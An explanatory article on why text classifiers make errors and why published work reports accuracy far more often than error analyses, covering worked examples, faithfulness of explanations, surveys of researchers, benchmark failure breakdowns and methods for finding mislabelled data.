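# Explaining the errors of text classifiers, and why this has lagged behind benchmark accuracy

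## Text classifiers, their errors and what counts as an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers are used to filter spam, flag toxic comments, and sort reviews into positive and negative (sentiment analysis). Developers usually train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, then test it on other labelled texts held back from training. The label that the dataset treats as correct is called the gold label, and a prediction that differs from it is a misclassification.

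A test of this kind yields a score, and published comparisons of classifiers consist largely of such scores. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) observed in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* that the vast majority of popular benchmarks measure only task performance, with metrics such as accuracy. A score gives the number of errors, but explaining an error means finding out what produced it, which requires some knowledge of how a classifier arrives at a label.

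### From words to a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, introduce classification through logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in wide use. The text first becomes a list of numbers, or features, such as how often each word occurs. Each feature has a weight, which training sets. For a classifier that detects positive reviews, a positive weight is evidence for "positive" and a negative weight is evidence against it. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is the logit, written z, and it can be any number at all. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

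P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the probability is above 0.5, the classifier predicts "positive". With three or more classes, each class has its own logit. A related function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

A constructed example, small enough to check by hand, shows an error arising. The classifier is a "bag of words": its only features are word counts, so word order makes no difference. Its bias is 0. It gives "slow" a weight of −2.0, "gentle" −0.4 and "superb" +1.2, and every other word, including "but", a weight of 0. A reviewer writes "Slow start, but a superb ending", and the gold label is positive. The calculation runs:

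z = −2.0 + 1.2 = −0.8

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.31

Since 0.31 is below 0.5, the prediction is "negative", which is wrong. The two lines above are the entire computation, so we can see exactly how the error arose. Errors in larger classifiers are harder to trace.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

Most current classifiers are neural networks of two main designs. An encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, passes the text through a stack of layers to produce a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the whole text. To turn an encoder into a classifier, developers add a final layer that computes one logit per class, then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled texts from the task. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) built classifiers this way from BERT and two related models in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*.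 The final layer is still a weighted sum, as in the constructed example, but its inputs are now numbers that the network has computed from all the words together, so a weight on one of them has no obvious meaning to a reader.

The other design asks a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, for a label. The prompt contains the text and the list of permitted labels, sometimes with a few solved examples. In *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 English datasets, Aarab (2026) set the task up as a multiple-choice question and took the answer token to which the model gave the highest probability. Others let the model write its answer and look for a label in it. *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) criticises both methods for using only a small part of what the model could output. The first uses the probabilities at a single position, and the second uses one of many possible continuations.

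This matters for explaining errors because many methods change something and measure how much the probability of the predicted class moves. Encoders supply that probability by default, but *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that an LLM that returns only a label does not. When Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models in *System1-Arena*, they needed three procedures to obtain probabilities from all of them. For LLMs with public weights, they read the probability of each answer label at the point where the answer begins. They asked closed LLMs to write a number for each option, then rescaled the numbers to add up to 1. The remaining ten models, built specifically for decisions, return probabilities directly. The numbers from the closed LLMs are generated text, so a method that measures how they change is not measuring changes in the model's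 logits.

Neither design is always more accurate. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, the best encoder led the best prompted model on news topics, with an F1 score (defined below) of 94.6 against 91.4, but trailed it on film reviews, with 94.8 against 96.5. Similarly, in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but most fell behind it on genre and topic. Newer LLMs have since overtaken those used in both comparisons, but stronger models still make errors. The most accurate model in the October 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 81.1% over 87 tasks that involve judging a given input, including text classification, moderation and forecasting.

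### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the prediction matches the gold label. It can mislead when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them.

F1 guards against this by combining two other measures. Precision is the share of texts predicted to be in a class that really belong there, and recall is the share of texts belonging to the class that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

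F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall. The pie classifier has a recall of 0, so its F1 is also 0. With several classes, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

F1 is a fairer measure than accuracy, but it is still calculated only from counts of correct and incorrect predictions. A confusion matrix, which tabulates predictions against gold labels, adds some detail. Jurafsky and Martin give one for a hypothetical email sorter that labels ten normal emails as urgent, but the matrix doesn't show what about those emails led to the errors. Similarly, when the classifier misses the positive review "Slow start, but a superb ending", the number of missed positive reviews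 rises by one, as it would for a review full of misspellings or one with the wrong gold label.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, make the same complaint about benchmarks for LLMs in general, where a wrong answer may come from bad formatting, a calculation error or a fault in the dataset. It is also harder to describe errors reliably than to count them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared an automated error inspector with two other AI models and with native speakers of eleven languages. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.85 and 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but between 0.05 and 0.35 on the category of error. The study attributes the low agreement to its own categories, which overlapped on half of the failures. It also used worked reasoning problems, so the figures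 are not estimates for text classification.

### Three questions about an error

Someone who asks why a classifier fails may want to know any of three things.

One question about a text classifier's errors is which kinds of texts it gets wrong. The answer describes a group, such as reviews that mix criticism with praise. Researchers call such a group an error slice if the model is wrong on it unusually often.

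Another question is what produced the failure, and the answer may lie in the text, the training data or the model. All three help explain the error in the constructed example. In the text, the word "slow" pulled the score below zero. In the training data, "slow" presumably appeared mostly in negative reviews, which would explain its weight of −2.0. The model can only add up the weights of words, so it cannot give more weight to whatever follows "but". These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. A developer who blames the training data would collect more reviews that call a good film slow, while one who blames the model would switch to one that takes word order into account.

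A gold label can also be wrong. Most readers would probably accept "positive" for this review, though a few might call it mixed. In other cases, what looks like a classifier error is the annotator's mistake.

An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Suppose a developer finds that the classifier does unusually badly on reviews containing "but", perhaps because such reviews often mix praise and criticism. The word helps identify reviews that the classifier is more likely to get wrong, but it does not cause the errors, because it has a weight of 0 and contributes nothing to any prediction.

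Some evidence suggests that developers struggle with these questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, surveyed 38 people who build language-processing models. Half found it difficult to understand why a model mislabelled certain texts, and 79% found existing tools difficult to use for spotting problems in the training data, such as incorrect labels. The respondents were students at one university and staff at one company, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

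### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many texts. Both are simple for the constructed classifier. Its list of weights is a global explanation because it applies to every review, and the sum −2.0 + 1.2 is a local explanation of one prediction.

The weights and the sum can't replace each other. A developer can learn from the weights that "slow" always lowers the score, but not how many reviews end up on the wrong side of 0.5 as a result. The sum shows exactly what went wrong with one review, but not whether the problem is common.

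Local explanations come in several forms. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining trained models, illustrate them with a short film review, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The gold label is negative, but their hypothetical model gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18. An explanation of that prediction could be a set of scores showing which words mattered most, the training examples that influenced it, an edited review that the model would treat as an opposite example, or a sentence in ordinary language written by a model. Two explanations of the same error may therefore have nothing in common, even if neither is false.

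### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also sound right but be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

The faithful explanation of the error in the constructed example is that "slow" counted for more than "superb". A plausible but false explanation is that the classifier chose "negative" because it treated "but" as a sign that the reviewer was about to withdraw some praise. Deleting "but" from the review leaves the score unchanged at −0.8.

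Checking this took a few seconds because the weights can be read directly. A neural network has no such list of word weights, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot make up for this by judging explanations themselves, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness against human-provided gold labels, because a method must be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. This second objection is crucial for the study of errors. Most people asked to underline the words that decide the review's sentiment would underline "superb", but the classifier's prediction came from "slow". An explanation that matched the human underlining would score well on plausibility but give the wrong cause for the error.

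An explanation that helps its users may still not reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness to people, or utility, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

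Researchers can test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's confidence falls. Sun notes that a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and that different tests rest on different assumptions, so a method can look faithful on one task or model and not on another. Validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

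### What each method needs

The choice of method also depends on how much access an investigator has to the classifier. A customer who uses a classifier over the internet sees only its output. Someone who has the model itself can also read its internal activations, the numbers that its layers produce on the way to a label. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much a logit would change if an input number changed very slightly. They still may not have the training data. Investigators who see only the output may also differ in what that output includes. The black-box methods in *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for explanations, don't use the model's internals but may use its probabilities, which some classifiers never return.

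| Method family | What it returns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting errors by hand | Categories of error and their frequency | Output only, with gold labels |
| Attribution by removing words | A number for each word's contribution | Output only, preferably with probabilities |
| Attribution by gradients | A number for each word's contribution | Gradients |
| Counterfactual edits | A small change to the text that changes the prediction | Output only; gradients for some methods |
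| Influence of training examples | Training texts with their estimated effect on the prediction | Training data, usually with gradients |
| Internal features | Patterns active inside the model during the prediction | Internal activations |
| The model's own account | A written explanation | Output only |
| Error slices | Groups of texts with a high error rate | Output on many texts, with gold labels; internal activations for some methods |

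## Why accuracy is reported more often than the causes of errors

Anyone who has calculated a classifier's accuracy already has what they need to sort its errors by hand: the texts, the gold labels and the predictions. Even so, researchers in language processing seldom seem to publish an error analysis, in which they sample a system's errors, sort them into categories and report how common each one is.

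### How often papers include an error analysis

Researchers have counted error analyses in papers on text generation, a neighbouring field whose systems write summaries or reports instead of choosing labels. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) had planned to use earlier papers to build an error taxonomy, a set of defined categories for sorting errors. Too few of the papers described any errors, so they counted the ones that did. Their count covered every paper at three of the field's conferences that presented a text-generating system as a main contribution.

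| Year of conference | Suitable papers | Papers that mention any errors | Papers with an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 |

Of the 71 papers, 42 mentioned no errors in the system's output, even though any reference to a mistake counted as a mention. Most of the mentions in the other papers were general or superficial. Only five papers included an error analysis, defined as a formal procedure for identifying and categorising errors.

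The share of papers with an error analysis rose from zero to 11% in ten years, but four papers are too few to establish a trend. *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, a follow-up by van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, cites another team's figure of about 23% for papers from 2021. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 11% from a year earlier, because the 2021 count included larger conferences and accepted papers that only showed examples of a model failing, which authors can pick as they like.

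None of these studies counted papers on text classification, so their figures may not apply to it. Error analyses should be more common in classification because errors are easier to find. Every mismatch between the prediction and the gold label is an error, whereas a person reading a generated summary must first decide whether anything is wrong with it. But researchers in text generation have good reason to distrust their automatic metrics, which gives them a motive to read the output. Accuracy is an exact count, so researchers who work on classifiers may feel less need to look further. It is hard to know which effect is stronger, but Schlegel and colleagues observed that most popular benchmarks measure only task performance, which suggests that classification has a similar problem.

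Even a paper with an error analysis may not explain any errors. Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021) limit error analysis to what is wrong with the output, because the output alone doesn't reliably show how a mistake arose. Suppose a match report credits a player with one goal when she scored three. The system may have malfunctioned, or it may have correctly copied a wrong number from its input. Similarly, a third of the reviews that a classifier mislabels may mix praise with criticism, but this doesn't show what caused the errors. Papers that establish the causes of errors are therefore probably rarer than papers that categorise them.

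### What researchers give as their reasons

For the follow-up paper, van Miltenburg and colleagues surveyed people who work on text generation. They received 72 responses, mostly from academics, but only 31 or 32 people answered each question about barriers. In these questions, respondents said whether each of nine changes would make them more likely to carry out an error analysis.

| Change | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
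|---|---|---|---|
| More time | 26 | 2 | 4 |
| More money | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| More attention from reviewers | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| An existing error taxonomy | 23 | 6 | 3 |
| More collaborators | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Dedicated annotation tools | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| A pool of available annotators | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| A template for crowdsourcing | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| A higher page limit | 16 | 9 | 6 |

The order of the top four means little with so few respondents. The gap between time and page limits is wider, and informative because the 2021 paper had put page limits first among the likely obstacles. Only about half of the respondents thought more pages would make a difference.

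Of 31 respondents, 29 wanted to see more error analyses. Fewer liked doing them: 17 of 30 found the work boring or tedious, and 17 found it enjoyable, with nine agreeing with both statements. Respondents who had done error analysis described it as slow, partly because the categories need several rounds of revision before different annotators apply them consistently. Still, 22 of 23 would consider doing another.

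These answers probably overstate the field's interest in error analysis. The survey went out through mailing lists and social media, and people who care about error analysis had more reason to fill it in. Its authors openly want to promote the practice. None of the nine changes addressed the possibility that researchers avoid error analyses because a list of mistakes makes a paper look weaker, and a respondent with that worry could honestly tick "more time".

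A shortage of time is also hard to separate from a lack of reward. Researchers who say they have no time for an error analysis have usually found time for other experiments, presumably because they expected reviewers to ask for them. The 2021 paper argues that if conferences readily accept papers without an error analysis, authors will understandably skip it. One survey respondent described error analysis as unnecessary for academic publishing but standard procedure in industry. This is one person's view, but it is plausible, because a company whose spam filter blocks invoices loses customers until someone finds out why, while an academic can publish the filter's accuracy and move on. If the respondent is right, counts of published papers understate how much error analysis people do.

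### Why a single score is easier to publish and compare

Scores are also easier to produce and compare than explanations. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which checks whether the model's answer is identical to the correct one. More than 90% could be scored from the model's outputs alone. Researchers can therefore test a new model on such a benchmark and publish the result without reading any of its answers, and readers can compare that result with earlier ones.

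Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by their benchmark scores, hide differences that matter to users. Two sentiment classifiers may both score 90%, but if one misclassifies misspelled text more often, a company whose customers type on their phones should prefer the other. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point to an example from text generation, a shared competition in which human judges gave similar ratings to systems that behaved very differently.

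Competitors on a leaderboard also have little reason to find out why a model fails. A researcher who spends a week reading errors moves up the table only if the reading leads to a better model, and the work may well help rivals just as much. For example, GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems whose creators published no error analysis. According to Bean and colleagues, other researchers later identified the types of errors that models made on it, and this guided improvements in later models. Some of the benefit went to people who had neither created the benchmark nor analyzed the errors.

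Another obstacle is that error categories have no common standard, which makes the results of two analyses hard to compare. One difficulty is that a single error often fits several categories. The 2021 paper on underreporting gives the example of a basketball summary that says player A scored two points, when player A scored one and player B scored two. The error could be classed as a wrong number or a wrong name, because correcting either would make the summary true. Classification errors can be just as ambiguous. If a classifier mislabels the review "Slow start, but a superb ending", one annotator might file the error under mixed opinions and another under ignored contrasts.

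The follow-up paper lists several error taxonomies for machine translation and for systems that turn data into text, but researchers have not settled on one. Perhaps they shouldn't, since a list that covered every task would be either very long or very vague. A sentiment classifier may need a category for sarcasm, while a toxicity classifier may need one for people who quote an insult to complain about it. One respondent preferred to base categories on the errors that actually occur rather than fit errors into an existing scheme.

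Nobody ranks models by their error categories because there is no standard for them. The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse for not publishing any categories, since a breakdown can help a paper's readers even if they cannot compare it with another paper's.

The effort of analysing errors only partly explains why accuracy is reported more often than the causes of errors. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods show whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance, and they usually take much less work than reading hundreds of errors. Authors more likely leave them out because nobody requires them than because of the effort.

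### What changed when conferences required a Limitations section

Some conferences have tried to change what authors are rewarded for. In 2018, COLING, a large computational linguistics conference, asked reviewers about error analyses and gave an award for the best one. It is unclear whether this had a lasting effect. Van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no research on how review forms influence what papers contain.

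A later reform provides better evidence. Two of the field's main conferences began to require a limitations section in every accepted paper, EMNLP in late 2022 and ACL in 2023. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,067 of these sections from papers published at the two conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used an LLM to sort the statements in them into types. On 150 papers that people had labelled, the LLM's F1 score was about 0.80, so the broad patterns are more reliable than small differences.

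The rule worked almost immediately. Fewer than one paper in ten had a Limitations section before it, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. This is strong evidence that conferences can change what authors include by making it a condition of publication. It also weakens the claim that researchers have no time for error analysis, because thousands of them found time to write this section, although a short section takes far less work.

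Since Limitations sections became mandatory, their median length has been only 138 to 150 words. By 2025, more than 65% of them included a limit on the scope of the work, such as having tested only small models or only English. The figure for 2020 was about 30%, but it is based on fewer than 100 sections, all written voluntarily, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Thaeprasit and colleagues also warn that part of the increase may be due to the spread of LLMs, which are expensive to test at large sizes.

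A limit on scope, such as "We tested only English film reviews", is useful to know but gives no information about the reviews that the classifier got wrong. Far fewer authors admitted to weak results. Among papers published at ACL from 2021 to 2025, 7.5% of long papers and 12.2% of short papers reported in this section that their method had performed poorly in some respect. The difference between long and short papers could be due to chance.

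Authors also tended to soften reports of weak performance by putting strong results first. A statement about strong results came directly before 23.3% of the statements about weak performance, compared with about 9.1% if the statements within each section had been in random order. In 2025, 90 papers had a Limitations section that stated no limitations. Some of these only proposed future work, which leaves readers to infer what the present work lacks.

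These figures don't measure how many papers contain an error analysis, because the study looked only at the dedicated sections and authors may discuss errors alongside their results. They do help to assess the complaint about page limits, since the main conferences give authors extra space for limitations and authors typically use it for about 140 words. More room alone would be unlikely to produce many error analyses. A requirement might, but the experience with limitations suggests it would need to specify what to report, such as a table of error categories with their frequencies. Otherwise many authors would probably write a paragraph that mentions no particular error.

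### Failure breakdowns in recent benchmark papers

Advice to benchmark creators has become more specific. Bean and colleagues include error analysis among their eight recommendations, mainly because errors help show whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose an LLM does badly on a sentiment benchmark, and half of its errors are answers such as "mostly positive" where the scoring program accepts only "positive". The score then partly reflects how well the model follows formatting instructions, so the benchmark needs fixing more than the model does.

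In the same review, about 80% of benchmark papers reported separate scores for subsets of the test, such as topics or levels of difficulty. These scores help show which texts a model gets wrong, but not what went wrong. They can also reveal weaknesses only in groups that the benchmark's creators thought of in advance.

Two benchmark papers from 2026 include breakdowns of failures. Neither is about text classification, but both show that authors can now publish such breakdowns alongside a ranking.

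*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) introduces QuestBench, a set of 256 research questions that students at Peking University wrote in fields such as law, history and literature. The models had to search the web for the answers. For responses that failed, an annotator read the record of the model's searches along with its final answer, then chose one of seven categories:

| Category of failure | Share of failures |
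|---|---|
| Did not find the relevant information | 32.8% |
| Inferred an answer without enough evidence | 24.8% |
| Gave an incomplete or off-target answer | 17.2% |
| Ran out of time or gave no answer | 9.5% |
| Confused similar people, documents or works | 9.3% |
| Misunderstood the question | 5.3% |
| Made an error in a calculation or rule | 1.1% |

This is far more useful to a developer than a pass rate. Better search would reduce errors in the largest category but do little for the second, where the model needs to detect that its evidence is incomplete.

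However, the breakdown covers only four of the thirteen models tested, all among the five lowest-scoring. The paper leaves the other nine, including the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to future work. About half of the failures come from one model, Kimi K2.5, because it answered each question three times. The paper also reports 1,457 failed responses, although its own pass rates imply about 1,250. The percentages therefore give only a rough picture of how weaker models failed.

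The other example is *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), which tested 12 models on 321 questions from Japanese financial examinations and found that most errors came from missing knowledge and few from faulty calculation. When the models were given access to the web and a terminal, which let them run programs, most improved by looking up what they had not known. The gap between the best model and the best one with public weights shrank from 12 percentage points to about 4.

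That second step makes the diagnosis more convincing. If missing knowledge was the problem, supplying it should help, and it did. The terminal could also have helped with calculations, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of knowledge. Still, an error category that predicts which repair will work is more useful than one that is only plausible.

The paper also gives some idea of how long close reading takes. One author spent about 12 hours comparing all 321 questions with the original examination papers to check that they had been converted correctly. Diagnosing an error is slower than checking a copy, and it may require a second annotator. Even so, most research teams could diagnose a sample of 100 classification errors, each perhaps a sentence or two long. Automated tools such as ErrorMap, which uses LLMs to categorise errors, may reduce the work.

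### When reports of failure mislead

Researchers may also have reason to be careful when reporting failures. Benchmark scores made it possible to see progress at all, and Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often lose sight of that progress when they write about models' errors.

One of Bowman's examples concerns SQuAD, a reading test in which models answer questions about short passages. In 2017, two researchers showed that automatic changes to the test could fool the best models but not people. One leading model from that year had an F1 score of 81 on the original test but only 39 on the harder of two altered versions. On that same version, BERT reached 64 and a model from 2019 reached 69, so the weakness had shrunk by about half in two years. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Their claim would have been hard to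 refute without a common test and a common score.

Studies of failure also tend to appear late. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Some of the studies could have used newer models with little extra effort. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

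QuestBench shows that the same thing can happen within a single paper. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models in the paper's error breakdown, passed 7.8% of the questions. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, passed 32.4%, but nobody has categorised its failures. Readers therefore learn more about the errors of the older model, which users have good reason to replace.

Developers still fine-tune older models such as BERT and its relatives for text classification, as Valdes Gonzalez did in 2026. Anyone who runs such a classifier needs to know about its errors, regardless of what newer models can do. But it is a mistake to present those errors as typical of text classifiers in general.

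Bowman also criticises test sets built by collecting examples that a particular model gets wrong, because that model will score zero on them however good it is. Error analyses carry a similar risk because they cover only failures. If 60% of a classifier's errors involve sarcasm, this could mean six errors in 10,000 reviews or 600. Even people who care mainly about causes therefore need the overall accuracy to interpret a breakdown of errors.

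Errors are still worth explaining. Bowman asks for better analysis, and proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Each of these can be stated in a sentence. Much of the delay in explaining errors arises because the people who build a model publish its scores and leave its failures for others to study later. For new classifiers, they could avoid this delay by analysing a sample of the errors in the same paper, so that the score and the analysis describe the same model and appear together.

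## Reading errors by hand: wrong labels, ambiguous texts and model mistakes

To explain a misclassification by hand, someone has to read the text and decide whether the model made a mistake, the gold label is wrong, or the text has no clear answer.

### The procedure

Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe the steps of an error analysis for systems that generate text, and most of these also apply to classifiers. Analysts first write down what they expect to find, because someone who expects sarcasm is more likely to see it. They then draw a sample of the misclassifications. A random sample gives the least biased picture. Selecting the model's most confident errors finds striking failures faster but doesn't show how common they are. The sample should leave out errors that the developers examined while building the classifier, since they have probably fixed those already.

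The next step is to draft categories, which analysts can take from linguistic theory, adapt from an earlier taxonomy, or create by reading a batch of errors and grouping similar ones. They then write guidelines that define each category with examples, including borderline cases, and run pilot rounds to find where the definitions fail. If an error fits two categories, the guidelines can set an order of preference or let annotators mark both. Readers need to know which rule applied, because the shares can add up to more than 100% when annotators mark both.

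At least two annotators, preferably people who did not build the classifier, should then categorise the errors independently. Analysts usually measure agreement between annotators with kappa or a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for which Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention 0.8 as a possible threshold. If agreement is too low, a table of the categories the annotators confused shows which definitions to rewrite before another round. The final report gives the frequency of each category and the level of agreement.

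For a classifier, the annotators also have to check the gold label. Ideally, they label each text themselves before seeing the gold label or the prediction, since either could sway them.

### What 60 errors can establish

Each category's share is an estimate from a sample. Suppose that 18 of 60 randomly chosen errors, or 30%, involve mixed opinions. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

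0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 60) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.12

The true share among all the classifier's errors could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. If another category has 12 of the 60 errors, its range is 10% to 30%, so the sample is too small to show which category is more common. A category that never appears in the sample could still account for up to about 5% of all errors.

Uncertainty falls slowly as the sample grows, and narrowing the first interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 errors. The formula also doesn't account for annotators' mistakes in categorising the errors, so the real uncertainty is greater. Sixty errors are enough to find the main problems, but usually too few to rank them.

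### Texts that every classifier gets wrong

Researchers can find errors worth reading by taking the texts that several classifiers all get wrong. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four classifiers, from a bag of words to BERT, on six English datasets that included news, reviews and tweets. All four misclassified the same 1,113 test sentences.

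The researchers tagged each of these sentences with as many of 19 labels as applied. The most common was "incorrect label", which they gave to 277 sentences, a quarter of the total. Other labels included mixed opinions (185), non-standard spelling (180), idioms (132), negation (97) and sarcasm or irony (58). They removed the 277 sentences and released the remaining 836 as a test set. They did not report agreement between annotators, so it is unclear whether other readers would have got similar counts.

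de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, drew on these categories for a more detailed study. They used three datasets in which every review is either positive or negative: product reviews from Amazon and two collections of film reviews, PangMovie and VaderMovie. For each dataset they fine-tuned BERT, then fed the vectors it produced to four other kinds of classifier. BERT and the four others all misclassified the same 216 Amazon reviews, 120 PangMovie reviews and 85 VaderMovie reviews.

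Every classifier relied on BERT's vectors, so a flaw in the vectors would affect all of them. Their shared failure on a text is therefore weaker evidence that the text is hard than shared failure by independent models would be. Barnes and colleagues compared classifiers that had less in common.

The team drafted its categories in two pilot rounds, set those texts aside, and drew 60 new ones at random from each dataset. Eight evaluators took part, four with a background in computer science and four in linguistics, and four of them read each text. They saw the gold label and the prediction, and said whether the model or the human label was at fault. They then chose one of six reasons:

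- sarcasm, defined broadly to include irony, humour and metaphor
- ambivalence, meaning that neither the positive nor the negative opinions predominate
- too few cues in the text
- an incorrect prediction despite available cues
- an incorrect gold label
- none of the above

The table shows what they attributed the errors to. The intervals are calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, which works better for small shares than the formula above.

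| Dataset | Model at fault | Gold label at fault | 95% interval for gold label | Unsure or no consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 33% (20 of 60) | 23–46% | about 17% |
| PangMovie | 65% | 16.7% (10 of 60) | 9–28% | 18.3% |
| VaderMovie | almost 80% | 6.7% (4 of 60) | 3–16% | 15% |

Chance could explain the gap between the two film datasets, but not the one between Amazon and VaderMovie. Amazon's high figure may come from how its labels were made. The researchers turned ratings of one or two stars into "negative" and four or five into "positive", so nobody judged the text. One customer wrote that a rope "completely broke off after a couple of months", but the gold label is positive. The customer may have clicked on the wrong star or been happy with the rope until it broke, neither of which a classifier could determine from the text alone.

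The 33% may also overstate how many labels were plainly wrong. The evaluators blamed the human label in 20 Amazon reviews, but gave "incorrect gold label" as the reason in only 13 of them. In VaderMovie, they gave that reason in one of four such cases.

The reasons differed between products and films. Ambivalence was the most common one for Amazon, at 30% in the paper's results section but 40% in its introduction, possibly because the higher figure counts only errors blamed on the model. Sarcasm was rare in product reviews but was one of the main reasons in both film datasets. Film critics may want to be funny, while people reviewing products mostly list good and bad points.

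Between 25% and 36.7% of the errors in each dataset went into "incorrect prediction despite available cues", which adds little to the fact that the model was wrong. The team therefore sorted 52 of these texts again, this time into ten linguistic categories:

| Category | What may mislead the classifier |
|---|---|
| Amplifier | Words such as "too" or "incredibly" |
| Comparative | A comparison in which only one side is under review |
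| Contrastive | Two opinions joined by a word such as "but", one of them dominant |
| Idiom | A phrase whose meaning differs from that of its words |
| Modality | "Should have" or "could have", which imply a shortcoming |
| Negation | "Not", "never" or negative words in a positive text |
| Non-standard spelling | Hashtags, or words run together |
| Reducer | Phrases such as "kind of" |
| World knowledge | People or works with a good or bad reputation |
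| New word or expression | Coinages that the model may not recognise |

Comparisons and contrasts made up 54.6% of the Amazon errors in this round. World knowledge accounted for a third of the VaderMovie errors, and idioms and new expressions for 37.6% of the PangMovie errors. These percentages are less precise than they look because they come from only 52 texts. Fourteen of those were from Amazon, so 54.6% represents at most eight reviews.

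As evidence that the categories work, De Andrade and colleagues report that evaluators reached consensus on who was at fault for at least 86.7% of texts and on the reason for about 81%. But they counted a text as having consensus even if only two of the four evaluators agreed, as long as the other two disagreed with each other. Under this rule, four people choosing at random would reach consensus on 78% of texts with three options and 65% with six. The Amazon texts provide better evidence. All four evaluators gave the same answer about who was at fault for 33 of the 60 texts, compared with about two expected by chance.

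### Finding wrong labels automatically

Checking every label in a large dataset by hand would be very expensive. Several methods use a model to pick the labels most likely to be wrong, so people need to check only those.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from each text's label and the probabilities a model gives for that text. The model must not have trained on the text, or it might have memorised the label. Cross-validation ensures this by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others.

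The method then sets a threshold for each class: the average probability that the model gives the class on texts that carry its label. Written out for class j, with n_j texts labelled j:

t_j = (1 / n_j) × the sum of P(j) over those texts

Suppose the threshold is 0.85 for "positive" and 0.75 for "negative". If the model gives a review labelled negative a 0.90 probability of being positive, the method counts it as a probable positive with the wrong label. At 0.80, the review would reach neither threshold, and the method would leave it out of the count. Separate thresholds matter because a model may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another.

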